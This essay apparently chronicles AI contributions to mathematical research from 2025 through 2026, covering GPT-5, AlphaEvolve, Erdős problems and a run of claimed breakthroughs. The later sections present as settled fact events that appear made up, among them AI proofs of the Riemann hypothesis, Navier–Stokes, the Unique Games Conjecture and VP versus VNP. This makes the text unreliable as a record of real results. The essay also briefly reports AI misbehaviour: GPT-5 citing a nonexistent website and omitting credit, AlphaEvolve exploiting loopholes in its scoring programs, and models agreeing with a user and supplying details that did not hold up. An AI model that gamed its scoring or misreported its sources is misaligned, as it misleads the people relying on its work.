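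GPT-5 first gave arguments for a wrong answer, at one point citing a discussion on a website that did not exist. When the researchers objected, it gave an elegant proof that at least n/2 sets, rounded down, are necessary. The researchers found a matching construction themselves and were excited to have an exact answer. Then they learned that Noga Alon had posted the same result almost three years earlier, with a proof identical to GPT-5's. GPT-5 had probably retrieved the proof rather than devised it, and it did not cite Alon.

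### AlphaEvolve's constructions

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, searches for mathematical objects that a computer can score. It works in a loop:

1. A person writes a program that scores any proposed object, such as a way of packing shapes into a square.
2. A language model takes some of the best programs so far and writes variations on them.
3. The computer runs each variation and scores the object it produces.
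4. The programs with the highest scores become the starting point for the next round.

The programs usually search for an object within a time limit, perhaps 100 seconds, rather than describing it directly. A single slow call to the language model can therefore start a fast search through millions of candidates.

AlphaEvolve's best-known result concerns matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers. The school method for multiplying two 4 by 4 matrices takes 64 multiplications of numbers, and Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes 49. Chen and Jiang report that AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 when the entries are complex numbers.

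Saving one multiplication matters because the saving compounds. To multiply larger matrices, a computer can cut each one into a 4 by 4 grid of blocks and treat the blocks like numbers. Each of the 48 multiplications then multiplies two smaller matrices, so the computer can apply the same method again. After ten rounds, which is enough for matrices with about a million rows, the new method needs about 19% fewer multiplications than Strassen's.

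AlphaEvolve tried 54 sizes of matrix. It matched the best known method for 38, improved on it for 14, and fell short for two. One of its methods takes 63 multiplications instead of the usual 84 to multiply a 3 by 4 matrix by a 4 by 7 matrix.

Other researchers soon improved the 4 by 4 result. By June 2025, *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025) had removed the need for complex numbers. *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026) gives a later version that works in any number system that allows division by 2, using 48 multiplications and 204 simpler operations.

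*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao et al., 2025) reports tests of AlphaEvolve on 67 problems from analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. The system matched the best known result on most, improved on it in several and fell short on others. Some of the 67 already had complete solutions, so a match was sometimes the best possible outcome. On average, preparing a problem took at most a few hours, which let a small team work on far more problems than usual.

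One of the improvements concerns Kakeya sets. Suppose each coordinate can take only the values 0 to p − 1, where p is a prime number, and that counting starts again from 0 after p − 1. Three-dimensional space then has only p³ points. A Kakeya set contains a complete line in every direction, and the problem is to make the set as small as possible. For primes that leave remainder 1 when divided by 4, AlphaEvolve found a set with at most

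p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8

points. When p is 5, this fits lines in all 31 directions into 53 of the 125 points. Mathematicians already knew the first two terms of the formula, so the improvement is only in the small remainder. Gemini Deep Think then proved the formula, and AlphaProof turned the proof into Lean. In four dimensions the proof was too hard for AlphaProof, and people had to check it by hand.

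Georgiev and colleagues also found that a small hint can make a large difference. In one experiment on a related type of set, AlphaEvolve found only a weak construction. When they ran it again and told it that a certain better size was possible, without explaining how to reach it, it improved immediately and eventually reached that size. Nobody can give this kind of hint for an open problem, because the best possible result is unknown.

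AlphaEvolve exploited loopholes in the scoring programs, and it did much better when an expert in the problem wrote its instructions. Georgiev and colleagues concluded that it is very good at finding constructions that are within reach of known methods but that people had not spent the time to find. They thought it was probably the wrong tool for problems that need deep new insights.

### A step in a quantum proof

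In September 2025 the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Freek Witteveen used an idea from GPT-5 to prove a theorem about QMA, the class of problems for which a quantum computer can check a proposed solution that is itself a quantum state. Such a check can wrongly reject a correct solution. Earlier work had made the chance of this "doubly exponentially" small, roughly 1 divided by 2 to the power of 2ⁿ. Aaronson and Witteveen proved that no method can do better if it treats the checking procedure as a black box.

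In their proof, the chance of acceptance is the largest of a long list of numbers between 0 and 1, all of which vary with an angle. The largest number in a list is awkward to handle with algebra. GPT-5 suggested adding up 1/(1 − λ) for every number λ in the list. This total becomes very large whenever any number gets close to 1. For example, 0.999 adds 1,000 to it. Known theorems limit how fast such a function can grow as the angle changes, which limits how close to certainty the check can get.

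GPT-5's suggestion worked, but soon after the first version of the paper appeared, Phillip Harris pointed out that multiplying together all the values of 1 − λ gives a simpler proof. He became the third author of the final paper, *Limits to black-box amplification in QMA* (Aaronson, Harris and Witteveen, 2025), which uses his function and credits GPT-5 with the earlier one.

### Erdős problem 848 in full

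The solution of Erdős problem 848 shows in detail how a model and several people could divide the work of a proof. A number is squarefree if no square of a prime divides it, so 10 is squarefree but 50 is not, because 25 divides it. The problem is to choose as many numbers as possible from 1 to N so that ab + 1 is not squarefree for any chosen numbers a and b, including when a = b.

One solution is to take every number that leaves remainder 7 when divided by 25. For example, if a is 7 and b is 32, then ab + 1 is 225, which is 9 × 25. Numbers with remainder 18 work equally well. Either choice uses 4% of the numbers. Erdős asked whether this is the best possible when N is large.

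Commenters on Bloom's site had made progress on the problem before Sawhney asked GPT-5 Pro about it. Wouter van Doorn had considered each chosen number a paired with itself. In that case a² + 1 must be divisible by the square of a prime, and only some primes have squares that can divide it, so at most about 10.5% of the numbers can qualify. Stijn Cambie had suggested that a more careful count would lower this bound.

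Sawhney gave GPT-5 Pro the problem and explained, based on Cambie's comment, where he thought the existing argument was wasteful. He asked for a proof along the lines of a "stability" argument, which shows that any set close to the maximum size must resemble the best known one.

**What the model gave.** After 21 minutes, GPT-5 Pro returned a long answer containing a new idea, which was to use a single member of the set to restrict all the others. Suppose the set contains one unexpected number b, with a remainder other than 7 or 18. If a has remainder 7 or 18, then 25 can't divide ab + 1, so the square of some other prime must. This is true of at most 36.7% of such a. Numbers with other remainders still have to pass van Doorn's test without the help of 25, and at most 2.74% of them do. The whole set can therefore contain at most

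(2/25 × 36.7%) + (23/25 × 2.74%) ≈ 5.5%

of the numbers.

GPT-5 Pro tried to continue from there to a full proof but made many errors. Sawhney and Sellke kept the idea and redid the details. They noticed that if b is even, then ab + 1 is odd, so 4 can't divide it either. This lowers the limit below 4%, so a set as large as the known one can't contain an unexpected even number. Similar arguments rule out unexpected odd numbers and sets that mix remainders 7 and 18.

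| Source of the idea | Idea | Largest possible share of the numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Van Doorn | Pair each number with itself | 10.5% |
| GPT-5 Pro | Use one unexpected number to restrict the rest | 5.5% |
| Sawhney and Sellke | If that number is even, rule out division by 4 | 3.8% |
| – | The set Erdős proposed | 4% |

Sawhney and Sellke describe GPT-5's step as "sandwiched between two layers of human mathematics", but it made the rest of the proof fairly easy. GPT-5's answer did not contain a correct proof, so a reader who looked only for one would have counted the attempt as a failure.

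### A better step size and Nesterov's method

Two other cases come from optimization, the study of how to find the lowest point of a function. Gradient descent does this by repeatedly stepping downhill, and the size of each step is the slope times a fixed number η. For a bowl-shaped function, the method reaches the bottom whenever η is less than 2/L, where L is an upper bound on how quickly the slope can change.

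*Are Convex Optimization Curves Convex?* (Barzilai, Shamir and Zamani, 2025) studies when each step lowers the function by no more than the step before. The first version proved that this always happens if η is at most 1/L, and that it can fail if η is above 1.75/L.

On August 20, 2025, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI gave that first version to GPT-5 Pro and asked it to improve the result. In under 18 minutes it returned a correct proof for values of η up to 1.5/L. If Dₖ is the amount by which step k lowers the function, and gₖ is the slope before that step, the proof shows that

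Dₖ − Dₖ₊₁ ≥ (1.5/L − η) × ‖gₖ₊₁ − gₖ‖²

The right-hand side can't be negative when η is at most 1.5/L, so each step gains no more than the one before.

But a second version of the human paper had already raised the limit to 1.75/L, which is the best possible. Bubeck knew this and had chosen the problem as a test. He checked that the model had not searched the web, and its proof was quite different from the human one. GPT-5 Pro had therefore produced the whole proof itself, starting from an earlier proof, but its result was weaker than the one already in print. Bubeck estimated that some experts could have done the same in hours and that most would have needed a few days.

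The question about Nesterov's method had no published answer. Yurii Nesterov's 1983 algorithm adds momentum to gradient descent, which makes it much faster. Mathematicians knew that the function's value approaches its minimum, but not whether the position always settles at one point. If the function is flat around its minimum, the position might drift back and forth across the flat region forever.

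Jang and Ryu (2025), in *Point Convergence of Nesterov's Accelerated Gradient Method*, proved with a great deal of help from ChatGPT that the method does settle on a single point. They started with a continuous version, in which a point moves smoothly instead of in steps. Suppose the point keeps returning close to two different places on the valley floor, where the function is lowest. Each place has a standard "energy", a quantity that never increases and so approaches a limit. Subtracting one energy from the other cancels the difficult terms, and the remaining terms imply that the difference between the squared distances to the two places also approaches a limit. But this difference is negative when the point is near the first place and positive when it is near the second, so it can't approach a limit unless the two places are the same.

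This work took ChatGPT more than one attempt. *Evaluating Frontier LLMs on PhD-Level Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports that Jang and Ryu gave the model the continuous-time proof, stated the extension they wanted, and went through its suggestions, discarding invalid arguments and keeping the facts that held up. They announced the continuous result on October 21 and the result for Nesterov's actual algorithm on October 24. That same day, another group of experts who had seen only the first announcement sent them its own proof for the algorithm, finished within three days of the main idea becoming public.

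### Full proofs

The strongest claim to a full proof in the OpenAI collection concerns trees, which are networks without loops. There are three possible shapes for a tree with five points:

```
  o
o-o-o      o-o-o-o-o      o-o-o-o
  o                         |
                            o
```

Let S, P and Y be the numbers of these stars, paths and forks in a larger tree. Bubeck and Nati Linial conjectured in 2013 that 29Y is at most 42P + 144S plus a fixed constant. This would mean that a large tree with many forks must also contain many paths or stars.

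OpenAI's researchers ran GPT-5 inside a program designed for mathematical research, without web access. They first asked it to prove a simpler inequality with a known proof, and it found a shorter one. Given this shorter proof, the system then proved the open conjecture. It split the inequality into one contribution from each point of the tree, then added terms that cancel when summed over the whole tree. After this adjustment, no point's contribution is positive. People only posed the two problems, rejected a few incorrect proofs and edited the final text.

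The same system solved most of a problem that researchers had posed at a learning theory conference in 2012. In this problem a network grows one member at a time. Each member has a hidden attractiveness of either 1 or w, and newcomers prefer to join members whose neighbours are attractive. The question is whether someone who sees only the final network can work out w. GPT-5 chose to look at the members with just one connection and proved that in a very large network their share approaches

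3(w + 1)² / (2(w + 2)(2w + 1))

This share is 66.7% when w is 1 and 72% when w is 10, so one can estimate w by counting these members. People had to supply some details of the proof. Bubeck and colleagues left open another part of the original question, which was how quickly the estimate improves as the network grows.

Christian Coester, an Oxford computer scientist, got a similar result from a single prompt. He asked GPT-5 Pro whether the cost of a natural strategy for making decisions without knowing the future stays within a certain bound. After 16 minutes, it produced a counterexample in which the cost grows without limit. Part of its justification was wrong, but Coester could easily repair it.

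None of these problems was famous. The 2016 paper that left the tree conjecture open had only three citations in ten years, so probably few people had tried to prove it. The system had failed on a few Erdős problems before the researchers turned to the tree conjecture.

### The interval as it looked at the end of 2025

By December 2025, five months after the gold-level olympiad results, there was reasonable evidence of a barrier between contests and research. Gowers had not yet seen a language model make a decisive contribution to his own work. He found GPT-5 useful for solving small subproblems and for showing him why his ideas would fail. One exchange saved him one to three hours. But when he asked open-ended questions, the models tended to agree with him and supply details that didn't hold up when checked. He did not think a model was likely to come up with the main idea for a difficult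 problem, meaning one that the standard tricks of its field can't solve.

Models often proposed plausible strategies that obvious examples rule out. Sawhney and Sellke suggested that this happens because mathematicians seldom write down why an approach fails, which leaves models little such material to learn from. Ju and Dong describe a different limit for systems like AlphaEvolve, which depend on a scoring program and don't develop the concepts that connect one area of mathematics to another.

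There was also a good case that no barrier separated contest mathematics from research. GPT-5 had already produced new proofs from a statement alone, so a language model could do original mathematics on a small scale. More thinking time also helped. OpenAI's internal models, which could reason for several hours, derived the 1.75/L bound that GPT-5 Pro had missed, and did so from the question alone, without the earlier paper. Mathematicians outside the companies were mostly using weaker systems than the ones that had won gold. On this evidence, the difference between contests and research could have been mainly in how long and how reliably a model had to work.

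The published cases couldn't settle the question because nobody knew the success rate. The 14 people who wrote the OpenAI collection, half of whom worked for the company, reported many errors but chose which cases to include. Few researchers had made a serious attempt with the best models, so a lack of major results was weak evidence that such results were out of reach.

An observer could fairly have rejected the strict claim that gold-level skill was already enough, since the important results it predicted for autumn 2025 had not appeared. The evidence for a lasting barrier was weaker because most of it came from one generation of models in its first few months of use. Someone who gave Gowers's experience the most weight might have expected the gap between gold medals and important results to last for years. But *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Moradifam, 2026) recounts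 how, in May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, which dates from a question Erdős posed in 1946.

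## How quickly research results followed in 2026

The first AI result that mathematicians valued for its own sake came in May 2026, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis came six months later. The last column of this table gives the number of months since the gold-level olympiad results of July 2025.

| Date in 2026 | Result | Months since July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| February | Public models prove two of the ten problems in First Proof's first batch | 7 |
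| March | AI solves its first problem in Epoch AI's open set | 8 |
| May | OpenAI's model disproves the unit distance conjecture | 10 |
| July 19 | Counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture | 12 |
| July 23 and 30 | Announcements that the Dinitz–Garg–Goemans and Maxwell conjectures are false | 12 |
| August 1 | Ten results from OpenAI | 12.5 |
| August | A complex structure on the six-sphere | 13 |
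| September | Navier–Stokes | 13.5 |
| October 6 | OpenAI's results on 372 problems | 14.5 |
| Early November | The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture | 15.5 |
| November 20 | The Riemann hypothesis | 16 |
| Late November | Linear-time minimum spanning trees, QIP(2) = PSPACE | 16 |
| Early December | Report of two proofs of the VP versus VNP conjecture | 16.5 |

In February 2026, public models wrote confident proofs for all ten First Proof problems, but experts found only two of them correct, as The Sociable reported. Many of the other early successes were Erdős problems. By September, according to He, Harmonic's Aristotle and Google DeepMind's Aletheia had settled 13 of the about 700 problems on Bloom's list, and an amateur with school-level mathematics had used an AI system to get a correct proof of problem 1196. The unit distance conjecture was far better known, and Quanta Magazine describes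 OpenAI's disproof of it as the first historically significant proof from an AI model.

### The Jacobian conjecture

On July 19, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture found by the company's model Claude Fable. *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (Gao, 2026) dates the conjecture to 1939. It concerns polynomial maps, which send each point to a new point whose coordinates are polynomials in the old ones. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches or shrinks space near each point. Where the determinant isn't zero, the map can't merge a point with its close neighbours. According to the conjecture, a map whose determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere has a polynomial inverse, so it never sends two different points to the same place.

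Alpöge's map takes (x, y, z) to the point with these three coordinates:

```
(1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
2x − 3x²y − x³z
```

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, but *On the Density of Polynomial Mappings Satisfying the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) records that it sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0). Checking this takes only school-level arithmetic. At the second point, for example, the last coordinate of the output is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. The same map refutes the conjecture in every higher dimension if it leaves the extra coordinates unchanged. The two-dimensional case is still open, and He admits spending a month discussing it with chatbots.

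Other mathematicians took up the result at once. By July 20 they had found an infinite family of counterexamples, and by July 23 they had a geometric explanation, in which the map sweeps out the tangent lines of a curve. Gao then found new kinds of counterexample in higher dimensions, with Claude Fable 5 helping on the proofs. In September, van den Essen gave a simpler way to find a counterexample in *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026). The result also disproved several other conjectures that earlier work had shown to be equivalent to the Jacobian Conjecture. One is Zhao's Vanishing Conjecture, for which *Alpöge's counterexample to the JC, Economic Stabilization, and Zhao's Vanishing Conjecture* (2026) works out explicit counterexamples.

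### OpenAI's ten results in August

On August 1, OpenAI announced ten results from an unreleased version of its model Astra. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) describes each as a solution to a long-standing open problem or substantial progress on one. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the problems had all been open for at least a decade and that the 249-page manuscript came with complete Lean proofs.

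In the headline result, OpenAI's model constructed the first known non-sofic group. A group is a set of operations that one can combine and undo, such as the rotations of a cube. Mathematicians sometimes study an infinite group by approximating it with shuffles of a finite set. For example, a clock face with a million hours can approximate the addition of whole numbers. Moving the hand 3 hours and then 5 is the same as moving it 8, so the clock matches ordinary addition exactly while the numbers stay small. A group is sofic if finite shuffles can approximate any finite part of it as closely as anyone likes. Mikhail Gromov introduced the idea in 1999, and for 27 years nobody knew whether a non-sofic group existed.

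One of the other results lowered the upper limit on how densely spheres can fill high-dimensional space. Another greatly tightened the limit on the size of binary codes, which are sets of messages that differ enough from each other for a receiver to correct errors. The model also disproved Connes's rigidity conjecture, which says that for certain groups, an algebra built from the group is enough to identify it. Quanta Magazine counts three Erdős problems among the ten.

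The batch also included new limits on what small circuits can compute and a result on quantum parallel repetition, the problem of how fast the chance of success falls when two players who share quantum entanglement have to win many copies of a game at once. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen (2026) recalls spending a couple of years on this problem as a graduate student. Yuen hadn't heard of the Jacobian conjecture before its disproof but cared deeply about several of the questions in this batch. This reaction is useful evidence because a specialist can judge which results matter better than a company can.

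*OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, reprints OpenAI's estimate that the tokens needed to find all ten solutions would have cost roughly $2,000 at a public model's prices, or about $200 per problem. People then prepared the manuscripts with the same model.

Mathematicians extended the non-sofic result even faster than the Jacobian one. *A torsion-free non-sofic group* (2026) presented a new example on the evening of the announcement. Its author had seen an early version of OpenAI's proof on July 31 and gone through it with two colleagues. In the new example, repeating any operation other than doing nothing never returns everything to its starting place. Kun and Thom followed with a more robust construction on August 7. By October, Sandhu and Thom had built on another of OpenAI's constructions to find a non-sofic group in the much-studied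 class of hyperbolic groups (*An example of a non-sofic hyperbolic group*, 2026).

### The six-sphere

The surface of a ball is called a 2-sphere because two numbers, such as latitude and longitude, fix a point on it. A pair of real numbers can be treated as one complex number, and the whole 2-sphere can be covered with overlapping maps that use complex coordinates and fit together smoothly enough for complex calculus. Such a set of maps gives the sphere a complex structure. The 6-sphere is the corresponding surface in seven-dimensional space, and its six real coordinates might similarly pair up into three complex ones.

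Engel (2026) traces the question of which spheres have a complex structure to Heinz Hopf in *Complex structures on $S^6$*. Hopf proved in 1948 that the 4-sphere and the 8-sphere have none, and in 1953 Armand Borel and Jean-Pierre Serre ruled out all other spheres except the 2-sphere and the 6-sphere. Mathematicians later offered proofs that the 6-sphere has a complex structure and proofs that it doesn't, but none was fully sound.

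In August, Alpöge posted a 108-page manuscript by Claude that constructs a complex structure. Engel rebuilt the argument geometrically, and his version runs roughly as follows:

1. Take a known surface made of doughnut-shaped curves, one for each point of a 2-sphere, with three exceptional points where the curve degenerates.
2. Use it to build a space with three complex dimensions, in which a four-dimensional doughnut stands over each ordinary point of the 2-sphere.
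3. Fill in the space above one exceptional point, and replace the pieces above the other two.
4. Show that every loop in the finished space can shrink to a point and that the space has no higher-dimensional holes to distinguish it from a sphere. It must then be the 6-sphere.

The construction comes with a map from the 6-sphere to the 2-sphere that respects the complex coordinates of both. A published result nearly 30 years old had ruled out any such map, so a mathematician who trusted it would have had no reason to look for one. Engel also notes that nobody has documented how Alpöge and Claude worked together, which leaves the credit unclear, but he believes that mathematicians now accept the proof because Claude also translated it into Lean.

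Within weeks, *A two-parameter family of complex structures on $S^6$* (Viaclovsky, 2026) described structures different from Claude's. *Yet Another Family of Complex Structures on $S^6$* (2026) lists eight further papers from that year on $S^6$ and closely related spaces. AI helped with at least some of this later work, since Engel used ChatGPT to explore the original manuscript and draft arguments.

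### The release of October 6

OpenAI's October release is better evidence than any of these individual results because it came with the number of problems attempted. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company gave its unreleased model about 4,000 problems and published results on 372 of them. The other figures in this table come mainly from Leech and colleagues, and the numbers of full and partial solutions are calculated from their percentages.

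| Measure | Figure |
|---|---|
| Problems attempted | About 4,000 |
| Problems with a published result | 372 |
| Solved in full, according to OpenAI | 63%, or about 234 |
| Solved in special cases | 27%, or about 100 |
| Counterexamples | 21%, or 78 |
| Average computation per result | About three hours of ChatGPT Pro |

Nearly four-fifths of the October results weren't counterexamples, and most of those prove or disprove a universal statement. This matters because most of the summer's famous results were counterexamples. The unit distance, Jacobian and non-sofic results each consist of a single object that breaks a general rule, so a sceptic could reasonably have suspected that AI was good at finding strange objects but poor at proving that something always holds.

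In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) highlights several results in computer science. One is a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimization problems it is too hard to compute an approximate answer even slightly better than the one the standard method gives. Another shows that random choices don't help a computer with very little memory (L = BPL). A third answers a question that Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg posed in 2007, and the answer is the opposite of what most experts expected.

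The release also covers the problem of colouring every point of a flat plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart share a colour. Mathematicians already knew that seven colours are enough. *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026) lists a proof that five are not, so the minimum is six or seven. It also lists a method for multiplying n by n matrices in about n^2.25 steps for large n. The best earlier theoretical methods took about n^2.37 steps, and repeating AlphaEvolve's 48-multiplication trick from 2025 takes about n^2.79. OpenAI warned that some of the results without Lean proofs could have problems.

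A few of the advances are tiny in practical terms. The release includes a faster Fourier transform, a calculation central to signal processing. It beats a barrier that had stood since the 1960s by reducing a factor of log n to about (log n)^0.9999999999999. On a billion data points, that saves less than one part in a trillion, before counting overhead. Aaronson doesn't expect anyone to use it soon but argues that the ideas behind such results often lead to practical ones later.

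OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that each result used, on average, about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. Most of the results came from one prompt to one agent, according to Dent (2026) in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. At three hours each, the 372 successes would take a single copy of ChatGPT Pro about 47 days of continuous work. If each failure used as much computation as a success, all 4,000 attempts would take 500 days.

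OpenAI's average covers only the problems that produced a result, so the cost of the failures is a guess. At the prices Leech and colleagues estimated, including them would raise the cost of each result to between $1,100 and $11,000. Individual results may also differ widely from the average. For example, the partial result on the Riemann hypothesis did not come from the standard procedure and probably took much more work.

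### Why success rates matter

Suppose one laboratory tries 100 open problems and solves 10, while another tries 10,000 and solves 50. The second has five times as many results, but its system is 20 times less likely to solve a given problem. A mathematician with one particular question should prefer the first system, but someone who wants as many new theorems as possible might prefer the second if attempts take few resources and failures are easy to recognise.

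The October rate of 9% falls to about 6% if only full solutions count. These are the more informative rates from 2026, including some from earlier tests:

| Attempt | Problems tried | Solved | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof Nexus, Erdős problems, spring | 353 | 9 | 2.5% |
| OpenAI, August | Perhaps 500 | 10 | Perhaps 2% |
| OpenAI, October | About 4,000 | 372 | 9% |
| GPT-6 Astra, FrontierMath Erdős, autumn | 68 | 2 | 3% |

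The August figure is hearsay. When OpenAI published the ten results, Willison (2026) pointed out that the company hadn't said how many problems the model had failed on. In a blog post later that month, the mathematician Frank Calegari repeated a rumour from San Francisco that the team had tried about 500 problems. theHigherGeometer (2026), a Mastodon user, quoted the rumour and calculated the 2% rate from it.

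Even if the rumour is true, the rise from 2% to 9% doesn't show that the model became four or five times better in two months. OpenAI may have chosen easier problems in October, allowed more computation for each, or counted special cases that it would have left out in August. Leech and colleagues also mention a rate of 45% from an earlier OpenAI announcement. The model is very unlikely to have got that much worse by October, so the sets of problems must have been very different.

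A fair comparison would give successive models the same problems and the same budget. This is difficult with open problems, because the easiest ones leave the set once they are solved. That had already happened with FrontierMath Erdős, so the 3% result there is compatible with the 9% result in October.

These success rates are remarkable for open research problems. A human mathematician who spent three hours on each of 4,000 open problems would probably solve very few. Low success rates slow a field down only if failures are expensive, and failures at a few hundred dollars per attempt mostly aren't.

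### Theoretical computer science in November

Results continued to appear after the October release, several of them from researchers using models that anyone could pay for. On November 23, the computer scientists Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted an algorithm for minimum spanning trees. Given the price of each possible cable link between a number of towns, a minimum spanning tree is the cheapest set of links that connects them all. The new algorithm takes time proportional to the number of possible links, so doubling the links doubles the work. No method can do fundamentally better, because any method has to read the prices. A method that relies on random choices had reached this speed in the 1990s, but the best-known guarantee without randomness was slower by a factor that grows so slowly that it would never exceed 4 in practice.

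Researchers had failed for decades to close that last small gap. Khanna, Putterman and Song wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", using the model 6.2 Astra, and that they had verified, simplified and clarified the work.

In the same month Yupan Liu, with help from AI, proved that QIP(2) = PSPACE. PSPACE is the set of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. QIP(2) is the set of problems for which an all-powerful but untrustworthy prover can convince a quantum computer of the answer with two messages, one in each direction. Researchers already knew that three messages were enough for every problem in PSPACE, and Liu showed that two are enough. Aaronson wrote on his blog that this would have been one of the top results of 2025, but that he had almost forgotten it a few days later.

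VP versus VNP is an algebraic relative of P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. It compares two ways of combining the entries of a square grid of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. The determinant is easy to compute, but the permanent, which adds all the same products instead of subtracting some of them, appears to be far harder. One measure of the gap is how large a grid is needed to write the permanent of an n by n grid as a determinant. A result in OpenAI's October release showed that the larger grid must have a side of at least roughly n³. The full conjecture, that VP and VNP differ, implies that no fixed power of n is enough. In early December, Quanta Magazine reported two proofs of the full conjecture, though P versus NP was still open.

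### Forecasts of research results

Few people expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that as recently as July, users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected one in the 2040s. A week before the announcement, their forecast was 2035. Many users don't update their forecasts regularly, so they probably expected a proof somewhat earlier than that, but nowhere near as early as 2026.

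Claude did no better. Before the announcement, it estimated a 0.05% chance of a proof within a 40-day window and called any estimate above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated". Its main mistake was overlooking that someone might be asking because a proof already existed.

Forecasters had made a similar mistake about the olympiad. The forum post *OpenAI solves some formal math olympiad problems* records two Metaculus forecasts for the first AI gold medal, one for 2032 and one for 2035. The gold-level results came in 2025. In 2020 the computer scientist Christian Szegedy made a more accurate prediction, almost as a joke. He extrapolated from chess and Go to suggest that computers would surpass people at proving theorems by 2030, and he recalls that colleagues didn't take it seriously. He had also been saying since January 2026 that the Navier–Stokes problem would be solved that year, though he expected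 Google DeepMind to solve it.

After the Riemann proof, one prediction market's probability that somebody would settle P versus NP before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50% in a week. Mowshowitz considers the rise an overreaction, although he thinks 5% was too low.

The Riemann hypothesis is a better test than most of the other successes because people had named it in advance. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, Eliezer Yudkowsky points out that until then, AI might have been solving whichever famous problems happened to be easy for it, since some of the thousands of open problems were bound to be. That explanation is much weaker for the Riemann hypothesis, which sceptics and enthusiasts alike had named most often as out of reach.

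### Whether the interval was short or long

How quickly research results followed the olympiad results depends partly on which one is counted. GPT-5 proved a minor conjecture about trees within four months. The unit distance result came after ten months, the Navier–Stokes result after about 13.5 and the Riemann hypothesis result after 16. Even allowing for some delay in writing up and checking, ten months is too long to fit the strict claim that gold-level skill was already enough.

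But all of these intervals are much shorter than we would expect if contest problems had little to do with research, since AI went from a school contest to the best-known problem in mathematics in 16 months.

The evidence on whether mathematicians use the results is mixed. Mathematicians extended the Jacobian, non-sofic and six-sphere results within days or weeks, as one would expect if thinking were the only limit. The October release was too large for them to do the same. A day after it appeared, Aaronson wrote that people had understood almost none of the proofs.

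The pace after May is probably more informative than the wait before it. Results arrived in geometry, group theory, number theory and computer science within about six months of each other, and He could find no pattern in which kinds of problem were solved. If each field had its own obstacle, the results should have been further apart. It seems more likely that one or two general obstacles disappeared sometime between the olympiad and the following summer. The exact timing is unclear because the available dates are those of announcements, and many of the most important results came from models that the companies had not yet released.

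## Whether new ideas were missing

One explanation for the delay is that research needs new ideas and the models of 2025 couldn't produce them. They could recombine known methods, which is often enough for an olympiad, but many open problems seem to stay open because those methods fail. If this is right, the delay ended in May 2026 because models began to produce new ideas, and the results since then should contain some.

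Mathematicians have now read several of these proofs closely enough to check. First, though, "new idea" has at least three meanings:

- Transfer is carrying a known method into a field that had not used it.
- Invention is creating a method or concept that did not exist before.
- Question-posing is finding a question worth asking.

A system could be good at one of these and very bad at another. A missing ability can explain the interval only if the results that ended it required that ability.

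### The unit distance problem

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A row of points with unit spacing gives n − 1 pairs, and a square grid with unit spacing gives nearly 2n. A square grid with a spacing of 1/5 gives about 6n, because each point away from the edges is one unit from 12 others. Four of these are five steps away along its row or column, and eight are three steps one way and four the other, since 3² + 4² = 5².

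Erdős used finer grids, which allow more neighbours, to get at least n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs, where c is a constant. That exponent is above 1 but approaches 1 as n grows, and he conjectured that no arrangement could keep it above 1 by a fixed amount. The best known upper bound, from 1984, is a constant times n^(4/3).

The unit distance conjecture had already attracted mathematicians' attention. In April 2026 Thomas Bloom put it on a list of his top ten Erdős problems, partly to answer people who thought AI's successes showed that all Erdős problems were trivial. A month later, an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture, generating the mathematics in one attempt. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a shorter version of the proof, with comments from nine mathematicians. One of them, Daniel Litt, calls the disproof the first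 result an AI had produced on its own that he found exciting in itself.

The construction starts by treating each grid point as a complex number a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers. In this system 5 factors as (2 + i)(2 − i), and dividing one factor by the other gives (3 + 4i)/5, which has absolute value 1. That is the three-four-five step again. The model's proof uses much larger number systems, roughly as follows:

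1. Choose a number system that contains i and many other irrational numbers. Each of its members corresponds to a point with f complex coordinates, where f measures the size of the system.
2. Choose a prime that breaks into many factors in this system. Dividing combinations of the factors, as with 5, gives many numbers whose f coordinates all have absolute value 1.
3. Collect the members of the system whose coordinates all lie within a fixed range, and plot only the first coordinate of each. Adding one of the numbers from step 2 moves a plotted point by exactly one unit.
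4. Let f grow. The number of points n grows roughly like A^f and the neighbours of each point like B^f, where A and B are constants greater than 1.

Since B^f equals n^(log B / log A), the number of neighbours is a fixed power of n, which contradicts the conjecture. Step 4 could fail because larger number systems usually become sparser, which would cancel the gain. Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich had shown in the 1960s how to build an endless tower of systems in which this doesn't happen.

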